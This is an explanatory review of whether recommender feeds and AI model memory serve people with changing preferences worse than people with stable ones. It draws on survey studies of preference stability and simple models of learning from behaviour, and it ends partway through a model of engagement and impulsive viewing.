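# Do AI systems serve people who change their minds worse than people with stable preferences?

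## What counts as changing one's mind, and how personalization works

Personalization means using data about a person to tailor what a system shows or tells them. Recommender systems rank items such as videos, songs or products by predicted interest, as in TikTok's video feed or the suggestions under a product in an online shop. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude keep notes on their users and draw on them in later conversations. Both rely on what a person has watched, bought or said in the past, which is a reasonable guide to what they want if their preferences are stable. It is harder to say whether this puts people at a disadvantage when their preferences are changing, a question that matters most for adolescents, people in crisis, people with mental illness and people whose moral outlook is shifting.

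Suppose Joan, who has drunk wine most evenings for years, stops in March. On the first evening, her data is unchanged. Her video feed still opens with cocktail recipes and vineyard tours because she watched similar videos to the end in February. Their share should fall if she swipes them away, but it may rise again if she lingers on one. The shop where she bought a case every month reminds her that she may be running low and suggests a decanter that other wine buyers liked. When she asks her AI assistant for a birthday dinner menu, it proposes a wine with each course because its notes from last year include her taste for Burgundy. She can simply tell the assistant that she no longer drinks. The shop gives her no way to say so, and the feed offers a button on each video and a keyword filter.

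Joan is invented, but Facebook's advertising data includes real people like her. In *How Alcohol and Gambling Companies Target People Most at Risk*, Hayden, Newton and colleagues (2024) studied eleven Australians who had been harmed by alcohol or gambling or were at risk of it. A phone app captured the advertisements Facebook showed them over one week. The University of Queensland (2024) reported that one woman who was trying to drink less had 25 alcohol-related interest tags, and that 123 alcohol companies had shared her data with Facebook. The Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education (FARE), which helped pay for the study, describes a man who had spent a year trying to gamble less. Almost two thirds of his captured advertisements were for gambling, often fifteen or more in a row. The study shows that trying to cut down had not cleared the tags, but with so few participants and no comparison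 group of people content with their drinking, it cannot show that people trying to cut down are targeted more than anyone else.

### From clicks to predictions

A recommender system starts from a log of which videos a user, Joan, opens and what she does with them. TikTok (2023) counts likes, shares, comments and follows, and gives more weight to whether she finishes a long video than to whether she lives in the same country as its maker. TikTok's *Control your scroll*, a one-page guide for users, also lists searches and watching time. The software uses the log to compute a user model, a compact summary of Joan's tastes that is usually a list of numbers. It then scores the available videos by how likely she is to watch or like them, often with a quick rough pass that picks out candidates and a slower one that ranks them. Joan sees the top of the list, and her reaction goes into the log. This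 creates a feedback loop in which the system learns from behaviour that its own choices have shaped, since Joan can click only on videos the feed has shown her.

The feedback loop between what people watch and what they are shown can strengthen within an afternoon. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts. One account searched for sports betting and watched 25 of the results, then watched in full any betting video that appeared in its feed and skipped everything else. Of the next 200 videos in that feed, 89 were about betting. An account that skipped every video got three betting videos.

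Much of the guessing rests on other people. In collaborative filtering the software ignores what an item is about and looks only at who consumed what. It pictures a huge table with a row for every person and a column for every item, most of it empty, and fills a gap in Joan's row from the rows of people who resemble her. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe the classic method as a weighted average:

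predicted rating = (s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + …) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here r₁ is the first neighbour's rating of the item and s₁ is that neighbour's similarity to Joan. Suppose a fellow wine lover with similarity 0.9 gave a wine subscription five stars, and a teetotal runner with similarity 0.3 gave it one. The prediction for Joan is (4.5 + 0.3) ÷ 1.2, or four stars. If the two similarities were swapped, it would be two stars. But the software computes similarity from Joan's recorded history, and in March nearly all of that history is wine. The prediction won't change until she has bought, watched or rated enough other things to be matched with different neighbours.

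A common refinement, matrix factorization, gives every person and every item a short list of numbers and adjusts these until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, point out that the standard version assumes each person has one fixed rating for each item. They find the same assumption in most of the newer systems built on neural networks. But some versions let ratings vary with time, and others model the current session separately from long-run taste, so some recommender systems can follow a change in preferences.

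### What an assistant writes down

The language model that writes an assistant's replies works from the text it is given, and memory puts old information back into that text. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a design in which a language model goes through past conversations every few sessions and extracts short statements about the user, such as a preference, a plan or an event. The model merges statements that belong together, and each statement carries a count of how often it came up and a record of the sessions it came from. When the user asks something new, the software retrieves the statements closest to the question in meaning. That closeness doesn't depend on whether a statement is up to date, so last year's note about Burgundy matches a request for a dinner menu as well as it did when it was new.

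How a system handles old notes when new information arrives therefore matters a good deal. *Cognis* (2026) describes one procedure. The system fetches the ten most similar stored notes, and the language model then chooses whether to add a note, update an old one, delete one that the user has contradicted, or do nothing. Without the fetching step, conflicting notes accumulate. When a user says "I've stopped drinking", the full procedure should replace the line about Burgundy.

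Designers also have to decide what the system should record. *MemBubble* (2026) prints extraction instructions that cover durable information, such as tastes, background and long-term goals, and exclude the user's momentary emotions or passing states. The rule is sensible but hard to apply at the time. If Joan types "never again" on a Sunday morning, she may be reacting to a hangover or may have decided to stop drinking, and she may not know which for months.

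Commercial assistants have moved from saving notes on request towards saving them automatically. Anthropic tells users that Claude does both. ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember this", and OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that they tend to go stale. A background process now uses past chats to rewrite the notes, and OpenAI released a much stronger version of it in June 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. That is a large gain, but OpenAI's examples are a trip that ends and a birthday party whose date passes. An assistant can correct those notes by checking the date, but it can't find out that way that Joan has stopped drinking.

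Users may not tell an assistant when their preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct answers after becoming a chief executive. If the assistant keeps replying with questions, it has correctly remembered a preference she stated but no longer holds.

### Five things that look alike in the data

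Suppose Joan's log shows fewer wine videos in March than in February. A study that looks only at the log cannot say what happened.

When a person loses her taste for wine, it may be a preference change, meaning a lasting difference between what she wanted before and what she wants now. Such a change can happen in a day, with a diagnosis or a resolution, or as drift, so gradually that only months of behaviour reveal it. If the system still acts on her taste for wine after the change, it is using an outdated preference and ought to discount the evidence for it.

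An apparent change of mind may be a fluctuation with mood, context or illness that leaves no lasting change. Many people give up alcohol for a month and then start drinking again. A system that discarded their history at each switch would serve them badly, which is one reason some of the models that Ekstrand and colleagues survey track stable and short-term tastes separately.

Conflict means wanting something on impulse but, on reflection, wishing not to want it. A person can be conflicted without changing their mind. According to FARE, one woman in the Australian study had been trying to drink less for ten years. Her conflict was stable, and her clicks over that time may have been very easy to predict.

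Joan's data can also change because of noise, or measurement error, while her preferences stay the same. Her husband might borrow her account, or her phone might keep playing while she sleeps. Star ratings are noisy too, since it is often unclear whether a person is judging the film in general or their experience of it that evening. Averaging over a longer period reduces noise, but it is the wrong approach for someone whose preferences have changed.

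Finally, a person may have unusual tastes. Even if these never change, collaborative filtering can predict them poorly because few other users share them. Ekstrand and colleagues note that models may be less accurate for smaller groups, and that averaging performance over everyone favours whatever works for the majority.

Repeatedly asking the same people the same question would help separate noise, fluctuation and change in their preferences. If two answers an hour apart disagree, that suggests noise. Over months, a shift that reverses suggests fluctuation, while one that lasts suggests change. Detecting conflict requires a separate question about what the person wishes they wanted, and identifying unusual taste requires a comparison with everybody else. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over thirteen weeks, which is long enough to detect a shift but rather short for judging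 whether it lasts. Click logs cover far more people but don't include answers to any of these questions.

The groups of most concern probably differ in which of these they show, though anything said in advance is a hypothesis. Adolescents might show a great deal of real preference change, and fluctuation too. They might just as easily watch whatever their friends watch, which would make them easier to predict than adults. Where they are a minority of a service's users, a poor fit could come from having different tastes from the adult majority rather than from changes in their preferences.

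After a death, a separation or the loss of a job, people's preferences might fluctuate at first. They may spend some weeks playing sad songs and looking up legal advice, which does little to predict what they will want the following year. Some of these shifts may become lasting changes. A newly separated man may well have no further use for holiday offers for two, but in the first month it is too early for him to be sure or for the software to predict it.

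Mental illness is too broad for a single hypothesis. Bipolar disorder suggests fluctuation between episodes, addiction and eating disorders suggest conflict, and depression might only leave a sparser and noisier record. Recovery from any of them could count as a preference change. People in moral transition, such as someone leaving a religion or giving up meat on principle, are the most likely to show lasting change, often as drift, with conflict for as long as old habits persist. They may also have few neighbours while they are moving between communities. Their logs could also mislead, because someone reconsidering a belief reads arguments they do not accept.

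### Four ways to be worse off

The most obvious disadvantage is that the system predicts a changing person's next choice less accurately than a stable person's. Researchers can measure this accuracy gap between the two groups. The gap would be good evidence that changing one's mind leads to worse service if it appeared when people changed, persisted, and was measured against stable users with equally long histories and equally common tastes. The recovery time is how long the gap lasts, counted in the interactions or days that the system needs to serve the new preference. The evidence would be weak if the changing group had low predictability, meaning that even the best possible predictor could not guess their next choice from their past ones. If the gap disappeared once the groups were matched on history length and how common their tastes were, or if it closed within a few sessions, that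 would count against the claim that changing one's mind leads to worse service.

Highly accurate predictions can also do harm. If Joan is in conflict, a feed that perfectly predicts her late-night clicks is serving a desire she is trying to give up, yet it will do well on every standard measure. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that a click reflects an item's value at that moment and may not reflect its value for a longer-term goal. To detect this disadvantage, researchers must ask people what they want less of, count how much of it they receive, and compare them with people who are content with the same habit. Hayden and colleagues did the first two but did not make the comparison. The case that conflicted people are served worse would weaken if the unwanted material dwindled once they tried to stop, or if on reflection they valued what they had clicked on.

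A third problem is the burden of correction, the effort a person must spend to make a system stop acting on an outdated preference. To test this on TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, had some skip videos on the old topic and others mark them "Not Interested", and counted how many such videos still appeared. Both signals reduced the number of these videos, and the button usually worked better, although users can reach it only by a long press or through the sharing menu. With assistants, users may have to make corrections in several places. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, fully removing a remembered fact requires deleting the saved memory, the chat where the user first shared it, and any trace in files or connected apps. Users can also tell ChatGPT in a sentence that a note is out of date, and if that reliably worked, the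 burden would be trivial. Nor would the burden particularly disadvantage people who change their minds if people with stable preferences spent just as much effort correcting wrong first guesses.

The last is being steered during the change, when someone halfway between an old want and a new one may end up wherever the feed pushes. Lankireddy and colleagues study a model in which recommendations draw users' preferences towards them while the algorithm treats those preferences as fixed. The model assumes this pull, so it is not evidence that the pull exists. Evidence would have to come from an experiment that randomly assigned people different feeds and asked them months later, outside the app, what they wanted. It would support the worry if people in transition ended up further apart than stable people did. If both groups moved equally, steering would be real but would not affect people in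 transition more. Ordinary logs are not enough, because Joan's clicks in June come partly from Joan and partly from what the feed showed her in April.

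## Repeated surveys: whose preferences change, and how much

The worry about adolescents, people in crisis, people with mental illness and people in moral transition assumes that their preferences change more than other people's. Surveys that put the same questions to the same people several times can test this without a feed influencing the answers. The results support the assumption fairly well for adolescents, at least for personality. Surveys of seriously ill people find plenty of instability, though much of it may be fluctuation or noise. The evidence on mental illness and moral transition is more indirect.

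### Everyday preferences over thirteen weeks

Li and colleagues' panel collected the data closest to what a recommender system or an assistant would need. Its 160 participants took seven surveys, about two weeks apart, and in each one rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some preferences were concrete, such as spicy food, and others were closer to values, such as making personal sacrifices to help people. Each participant also named something new they expected to do before the next survey, such as a first trip abroad, and picked six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated those six again.

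The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had taken place or were under way. After 17.5% of these, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, say from 2 to 5. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, and used the result to set how often the simulated users in HorizonBench, their test of AI assistants, change their minds. The figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 69.6% at one point, 45.7% at two and 6.6% at four. Requiring at least two ratings to move also leaves out events that greatly changed only one preference, as would happen if giving up alcohol changed Joan's taste for wine and nothing else on her list.

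The 17.5% estimate includes no comparison with a fortnight in which nothing special happened, so it should not be read as the chance that a life event changes someone's preferences. Ratings can change without such an event. Suppose each of the six ratings had a 13% chance of moving three points for unrelated reasons, independently of the others. Then about 17.5% of events would meet the criterion even if they had no effect. The true background rate may be much lower than 13%, but we can't determine it from the published estimate. Li and colleagues left out events that participants had cancelled or postponed, which could have served as a rough comparison. They have released the data, so someone could still make that comparison.

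Two weeks is also too short to show that a change lasts. A participant who came home enthusiastic from a first hiking trip counts the same as one who took up hiking for good. Later surveys included the same preference questions, so the data could show how many of the large changes reversed.

The panel data don't allow a comparison between the groups of concern and other people. All but one or two of the participants were between 18 and 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The main estimate concerns experiences people had planned, which excludes most crises, and all 160 participants completed every survey, which someone in the middle of a breakdown might not manage. The results do suggest that ordinary young adults are a less stable baseline for comparison than one might assume, since at least two of their six ratings often moved by two points within two weeks.

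### Adolescents and adults

Psychologists have studied how age affects personality for far longer than anyone has studied how it affects everyday tastes. They usually measure rank-order stability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A value of 1 means everyone kept the same rank, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 such correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. Over a standard gap of 6.7 years, stability rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Squaring these correlations shows that an old score accounts for about 29% of the later differences between college students and about 55% of those between people in their fifties and sixties. A newer meta-analysis,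 *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), used studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people. It confirmed the rise in early life but found little further increase after 25. Their results differ for middle age, but both found that adolescents are less stable than adults.

Vocational interests, such as a liking for scientific or artistic work, follow a similar course. Their stability barely changes through much of adolescence, rises sharply between 18 and 22, and then stays level until about 40. They are also more stable than personality traits, so a teenager's liking for particular subjects or activities may change less than her personality scores.

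Low stability across an age group does not necessarily mean that every member is changing. *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, a study of Spanish adolescents aged 12 to 15, summarises earlier work in which most adolescents showed no significant change. Fewer than 10% changed in their overall profile, the pattern of which traits were high and which were low. A low correlation between surveys could come from a minority who change a great deal, or from many small changes too slight to detect in any one person. It could also be noise, if younger people answer questionnaires less carefully. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* surveyed the same college students four times, and for most traits their answers agreed more closely between the last two surveys than between the first two. That fits the idea that people settle with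 age, but the students may also have got used to the questions.

Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If all fourteen-year-olds lost interest in cartoons at the same rate, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect, but a feed full of cartoons would be out of date for all of them. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants aged 14 and over. Over a lifetime, average personality scores changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income did, and often more. The researchers also surveyed 887 Americans, who expected personality to change less than almost anything else they were asked about.

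Shared changes may be easier for a recommender system to handle. Collaborative filtering can use data from slightly older users to predict what tends to follow cartoons, but it has much less to go on when one teenager's tastes change differently from her peers'. Low rank-order stability is therefore the more worrying finding for adolescents. It describes change over years, though, so it can't show whether they also fluctuate more from day to day. Personality scores also don't measure taste in videos or music, for which records of what young people listen to are better evidence.

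### Moods, contexts and mental illness

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that in personality research, most of the variation in trait-related behaviour comes from the same person acting differently from one moment to the next. A man with a stable personality may be talkative at dinner and silent in meetings every week for twenty years. A researcher who observed him once in each setting might conclude that he had changed.

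Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much of what people write online depends on such temporary states. They took three posts by each of 1,667 users of Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, choosing people who had posted in at least three different forums. A language model then estimated each author's standing on 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, as expressed in that post. The researchers divided the variation in two:

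stable share = variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation within people)

Stable differences between people accounted for 26 to 28% of the variation, and the other 72 to 74% was within persons. Harry and colleagues conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as lasting differences between them do.

That conclusion is too strong, because the variation within people includes measurement error, as *Personas Are Not People* also points out. The error could be large, since Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods that barely agreed on individual scales, with an average correlation of 0.06. They reply that the methods agreed much better, at 0.71, on the shape of a post's whole profile. But some of the scales run to 5 and others to 7, which could produce similar shapes whatever the post contained. There is stronger evidence that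 at least some of the variation is real, because both methods scored posts in a forum about suicide higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum. The 72 to 74% is best read as a mix of real fluctuation and measurement error, in unknown proportions.

None of this is evidence of preference change, because the study compares forums and doesn't track how anyone's posts developed over time. Harry and colleagues say that a person who sounds anxious in one place and ambitious in another has not changed. The practical danger is that a recommender system or an assistant may mistake a passing mood for a new preference.

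The Reddit data include 129 posts from a forum about depression and 43 from one about suicide, but they can't show whether people with depression fluctuate more than others, because that would take several posts from each person, both with and without the illness. *Personality Stability and Change* suggests they might, since it found that measures of maladaptive traits were less stable over time than measures of adaptive ones. But a high score on such a measure is not a diagnosis, and the result concerns how people rank relative to one another over long periods, not their mood.

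A direct test would repeatedly survey people with bipolar disorder, people with depression and a comparison group about the same everyday preferences. The surveys would have to be frequent enough to catch individual episodes and continue long enough to show whether old preferences returned afterwards. Until such results exist, it is a reasonable guess that preferences fluctuate in bipolar disorder without much lasting change.

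### Wishes about treatment near the end of life

Doctors have reason to ask seriously ill patients the same question more than once, because a hospital may have to act on a patient's written refusal of resuscitation years after she signed it. Of the groups in the survey evidence, these patients are the closest to people in crisis. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. The studies covered choices about life-sustaining treatment, preferred place of death and broader goals such as living longer or being comfortable. In ten of them, more than half of the patients changed their answer.

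The reviewers counted a patient as unstable if an answer changed even once, so the result depends on how many times the researchers asked. Patients whose wishes never change might still give the opposite answer one time in ten, because they are tired or misread the question. Of these patients, 18% would appear to have changed their minds if asked twice, and 52% if asked seven times, the most in any of the 25 studies.

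Across the fifteen better studies, each additional assessment was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their wishes, while the length of follow-up made no detectable difference. If wishes drifted steadily in one direction, longer studies should have found more change. Fifteen studies are too few to rule out drift, but the pattern fits fluctuation and noise better. Murali and colleagues also describe a separate study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every twelve hours. The answers rose and fell with the patients' health and emotions, which also fits fluctuation better than steady drift.

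Emotional distress may play a part. Depression, psychological distress and hopelessness were each linked to changed wishes, but in only one study each, and the depression study did not specify how patients' wishes changed. Results for poor well-being were mixed, and in one study people with poor well-being were less likely to change their wishes. Nine studies looked for an effect of age and none found one, but all the patients were adults, so these results don't cover teenagers. The review also excluded studies of the general population, so it can show that seriously ill people often change their answers, but not that they do so more than healthy people would.

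How stable a patient's preferences seem depends partly on the question. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed 82 frail older people for 24 weeks, 64 of whom stayed to the end. Participants rated the importance of six aims three times. Only 61% were consistent about extending life, compared with 80% or more for each of the other five aims, such as being comfortable and staying out of hospital. Extending life may be the hardest aim to rate because living longer can mean less comfort or independence. A system that distrusted everything a patient had said before her illness would probably discard many preferences she still held.

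### A changed moral view or an inconsistent answer

People who aren't ill also give unstable answers when a choice is hard. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked volunteers which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in the years of life they could gain, their dependants and how long they had waited. Each participant had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with sixty comparisons per session. Six of the sixty kept recurring in a different layout. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

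When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people hardly ever departed from their usual answer. On controversial pairs of patients, they did so about 5 to 14% of the time according to the detailed results, although the paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 18%. Carelessness does not seem to be the reason, since people in the second study took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. They were also least consistent when the two patients scored nearly equal by the weights each participant gave to the features. Someone who finds two options almost equally good may choose differently on different days without having changed her mind.

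Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each day's answers and checked how often a person's models from two different days made the same choice. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. For comparison, models of an imaginary participant who always applied one fixed rule agreed on only about 89%. More than half of the disagreement between a real participant's models is therefore the kind that comes from inferring someone's principles from sixty answers. Any system that infers what a person cares about from a short history will have the same problem.

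*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20% of the time, again mostly on difficult pairs. Models fitted to different sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, as they would if preferences had really changed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

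This study comes closer than the others to measuring an accuracy gap. The researchers trained a model on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The model's error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their fitted principles than for people who were stable in both. That gap alone is weak evidence of worse service, because the unstable group's choices may simply have been harder to predict. But the unstable group's error rate also tended to rise as the predicted questions got further from the ones used for training. This trend was significant in three of four tests and close to significant in the fourth. If these people's answers had only been noisy, the error rate would have stayed flat, so some of them were probably moving away from their earlier principles, or at least getting tired.

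Both teams used a measure of stability that can't distinguish a change of mind from noise in the answers. It is the share of the time that a person gives her most common answer. Suppose one participant favours the younger patient in her first five sessions, thinks it over, and favours the older one in her last five, while another alternates from day to day. Both score 50%, the lowest possible. A changed view should appear in the order of the answers as a single, lasting switch, and it should carry over to similar cases. A person who has changed her view can often give a reason for it, too. Repeating questions within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, would help to measure the noise.

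Reasons are harder to collect than choices, but they can reveal changes that choices don't. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether some feature of a patient was relevant while explaining their decisions. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) asked older people twice about their priorities for the end of life. Some made the same choice for new reasons, and others made a new choice that nothing in their reasoning explained. Click logs would show the change in the second group but not in the first.

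The kidney studies recruited ordinary survey-takers and followed them for about two weeks. In the larger study, two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks dropped out before completing three sessions, and they may well have included people whose lives were in upheaval. Someone leaving a religion may take years to do so and could give steady answers about kidneys the whole time.

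## Theory: how learning from past behaviour affects people who change

Surveys can show that people's preferences change, but not how this puts them at a disadvantage when software learns from their behaviour. A system simple enough to work through by hand shows where the disadvantage comes from.

### A running average

Suppose a system wants to know what share of Joan's interest goes to wine. It keeps a single estimate and updates it each time she chooses between wine and something else:

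new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × observation

The observation is 1 if she chose wine and 0 if she didn't. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much each new choice counts. Real recommender systems are far more complicated, but every system that learns from past behaviour needs some way to set how quickly old evidence loses influence.

Now suppose Joan's true interest in wine has been 0.9 for years and drops overnight to 0.1. The estimate starts 0.8 too high, and each new observation removes, on average, a fraction w of the remaining error. After k observations, the expected estimate is:

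0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − w)ᵏ

The estimate falls below 0.5, so that wine no longer counts as Joan's main interest, after 14 observations if w is 0.05 and after 4 if w is 0.2. It comes within 0.05 of the true value after 55 observations if w is 0.05 and after 13 if w is 0.2. How long this takes depends on the service. Someone swiping through videos can supply 14 observations in a few minutes, while a shop where Joan makes one purchase a month would need more than a year to collect that many.

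The larger weight is clearly better for Joan, but it is worse for a person whose interest stays at 0.9. One in ten of her choices is still something other than wine, and with w at 0.2 each of those knocks a fifth off the estimate. If her choices are independent of one another, the variance of the estimate settles at:

w ÷ (2 − w) × 0.9 × 0.1

That gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 at the smaller weight and 0.10 at the larger one, so the system that adapts faster is twice as noisy for her.

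A designer who uses one weight for everybody therefore has to trade off error for people who change against error for people who don't. Over the 50 observations after Joan's change, the average squared error for a steady user is 0.002 at the smaller weight and 0.010 at the larger. For Joan it is 0.120 and 0.033. If the designer chooses between these two weights by average error across all users, the smaller one is better as long as fewer than about 8% of users have changed like Joan. The threshold is well below half because her errors are so much bigger than a steady user's. If the designer can choose any weight, the best value is about 0.035 when 1% of users have changed and about 0.23 when half have. Joan would then need 20 observations in the first population but only 3 in the second. Minimizing average error favours the larger group even if nobody intends it, and people who change wait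 longer when there are fewer of them.

The weight doesn't have to be the same for everyone, though. A system could raise it after surprising behaviour, for instance three choices in a row that aren't wine. For a user whose interest in wine is steady at 0.9, any given three choices have a 0.1% chance of triggering that rule, compared with 73% after a drop to 0.1. A large, abrupt change is therefore easy to detect. If someone's interest fell only from 0.6 to 0.4, the chances would be 6% before the change and 22% after it, and the rule would often be wrong. Fluctuation would also cause false alarms, for instance if someone skipped wine for three evenings after a hangover.

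On this reasoning, people who change abruptly and use a service heavily should be at a disadvantage only briefly. The disadvantage should last longest for people whose preferences change gradually or only slightly, and for people who rarely use the service.

### When the feed rarely shows the new interest

The calculation above assumes that Joan is always free to choose between wine and something else. In a feed, she can click only on what appears. Suppose she has taken up running, but the feed shows her only one running video for every 19 wine videos and learns only from clicks. She clicks every running video and no wine video. Each click is an observation of 0 for wine, so with w at 0.05 the estimate after k clicks is 0.9 × 0.95ᵏ. That falls below 0.5 after 12 clicks, which take 240 videos, because the 228 wine videos she ignores don't change the estimate.

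The 240-slot result depends on two design choices. If the system counted a skipped wine video as evidence against wine, 12 slots would be enough. If running's share of the feed always equalled one minus the estimate for wine, Joan would need about 48 slots on average. A feed that showed only the topic with the highest estimate would never detect that she runs. TikTok probably needs fewer than 240 slots, since Kaplan and colleagues found that skipping videos on a topic reduced how many appeared.

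Even 240 slots may not be a long time, since the average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day on the Chinese short-video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). The paper's experiment also gives the best evidence from real users that a small change in what a feed shows can have lasting effects. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the scores of short clips of celebrities telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. It did this only between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once one such clip had appeared in their feed.

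Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a sleep reminder, against 2% of the second. The campaign backfired, with night-time use in the first group 14.75% higher during the campaign week and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The mix of videos changed too, with slightly more on games, anime and sports and slightly less on books and current affairs. The researchers' explanation is that the feed had shown some people so little celebrity content that it had no data on whether they liked it, and ordinary use would never have produced any. A single clip supplied that data, and the system changed its recommendations.

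The platform assigned people at random, so the campaign must have caused the changes in use and in the feeds. The explanation is less certain. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later for any reason would have seen a different mix of videos. Also, in relative terms, celebrity entertainment's share of the feed over the following eight weeks was only 0.6% higher than in the comparison group, while the share of games was 3.9% higher. And if the explanation is right, the feed had missed an interest that people already had, whereas Joan's running is new. In both cases, though, a feed that rarely shows a topic has little data about it.

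A push towards unfamiliar material doesn't always last. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a six-week experiment by Liang and Willemsen with four groups of Spotify users. People explored more at first and then gradually less, but some of the change in their listening profiles remained.

### How predictable could a person be?

To separate slow learning from low predictability, researchers need to know how well the best possible predictor would do. Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, prove a result that seems like it might provide this benchmark.

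Their result uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a person's next choice is, given her history. If P(x) is the probability that she chooses item x next, the entropy is:

S = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

The sum runs over all items, and ln is the natural logarithm. If her next choice is certain, S is 0. If she is equally likely to choose any of four items, S is ln 4, or about 1.39. More generally, exp(S) is the number of equally likely options that would make her next choice just as uncertain.

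The proof takes a few lines. The best a predictor can do is to name the most likely item, so its hit rate is that item's probability, p. No item is more likely than that, so −ln P(x) is at least −ln p for every item. Now average both sides over all items, giving each the weight P(x). The left side becomes S and the right side stays the same, so S is at least −ln p. Rearranging gives:

best possible hit rate ≥ exp(−S)

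This holds whatever the person's preferences are like, but it is a lower bound, so the best predictor may do better. For a person who is equally likely to choose any of four videos, the bound is 25%, and no predictor can beat it. Another person chooses her favourite 70% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among thirteen other videos. She has almost the same entropy, 1.38, and almost the same bound, yet a predictor that always named her favourite would be right 70% of the time. With a million videos to choose from, the best predictor for a person with this entropy could be right anywhere between 25% and about 92% of the time.

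A low bound therefore doesn't prove that a person is hard to predict, let alone hard to serve. Someone who would happily watch any of four videos is well served by a feed that contains all four, even if nobody can predict which she will open first. In one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, a million film ratings from 6,040 people, the best model they tried predicted the next film correctly only 7% of the time, but its top twenty guesses included that film 39% of the time.

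How predictable someone is also depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose Joan watches only wine videos until the end of June and only running videos afterwards. If we count how often each topic occurs over the whole year and ignore the order, her entropy is ln 2 and the bound is 50%. But a rule that predicted the same topic as last time would be wrong only once. Xu and colleagues make a similar point with artificial users who switch at random between five sets of interests. For a predictor that always knows which set is current, the best possible hit rate is the same however often the users switch. In this model, change reduces accuracy only because the system has to find out that it has happened.

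With real users, the probabilities are unknown, so researchers have to estimate entropy from a limited history. This weakens the guarantee, because underestimating S makes the bound too high. Xu and colleagues find that their estimates rank datasets by difficulty in nearly the same order as the accuracy of trained models does. They also apply the estimates to groups of users.

### When engagement misreports what someone wants

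The discussion so far has treated a click as a sign of what Joan wants, but it may not be one if she has conflicting desires. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a platform tries to make such people happy but can observe only how long they stay.

Their model divides a person into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, whose preferences count as what the person really wants. A visit has two stages. In the first, the reflective self is still enjoying the visit. Each item is worth v to her on average and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she wants to go on with probability q, so this stage lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough. But each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which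 case she watches the next one anyway. These unwanted items number p ÷ (1 − p) on average, and each costs her W and gives her nothing. Putting the stages together:

expected items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected benefit per visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content, by analogy with potato chips.

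Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), Joan watches five items and gets a benefit of 5. At p = 0.5, she watches six items and her benefit falls to 4. At p = 0.8, she watches nine and her benefit is 1. At p = 5/6, she watches ten and gains nothing, and if p rises any further, she quits. A platform that raised p as long as visits kept getting longer would therefore end up at 5/6, where a visit is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies.

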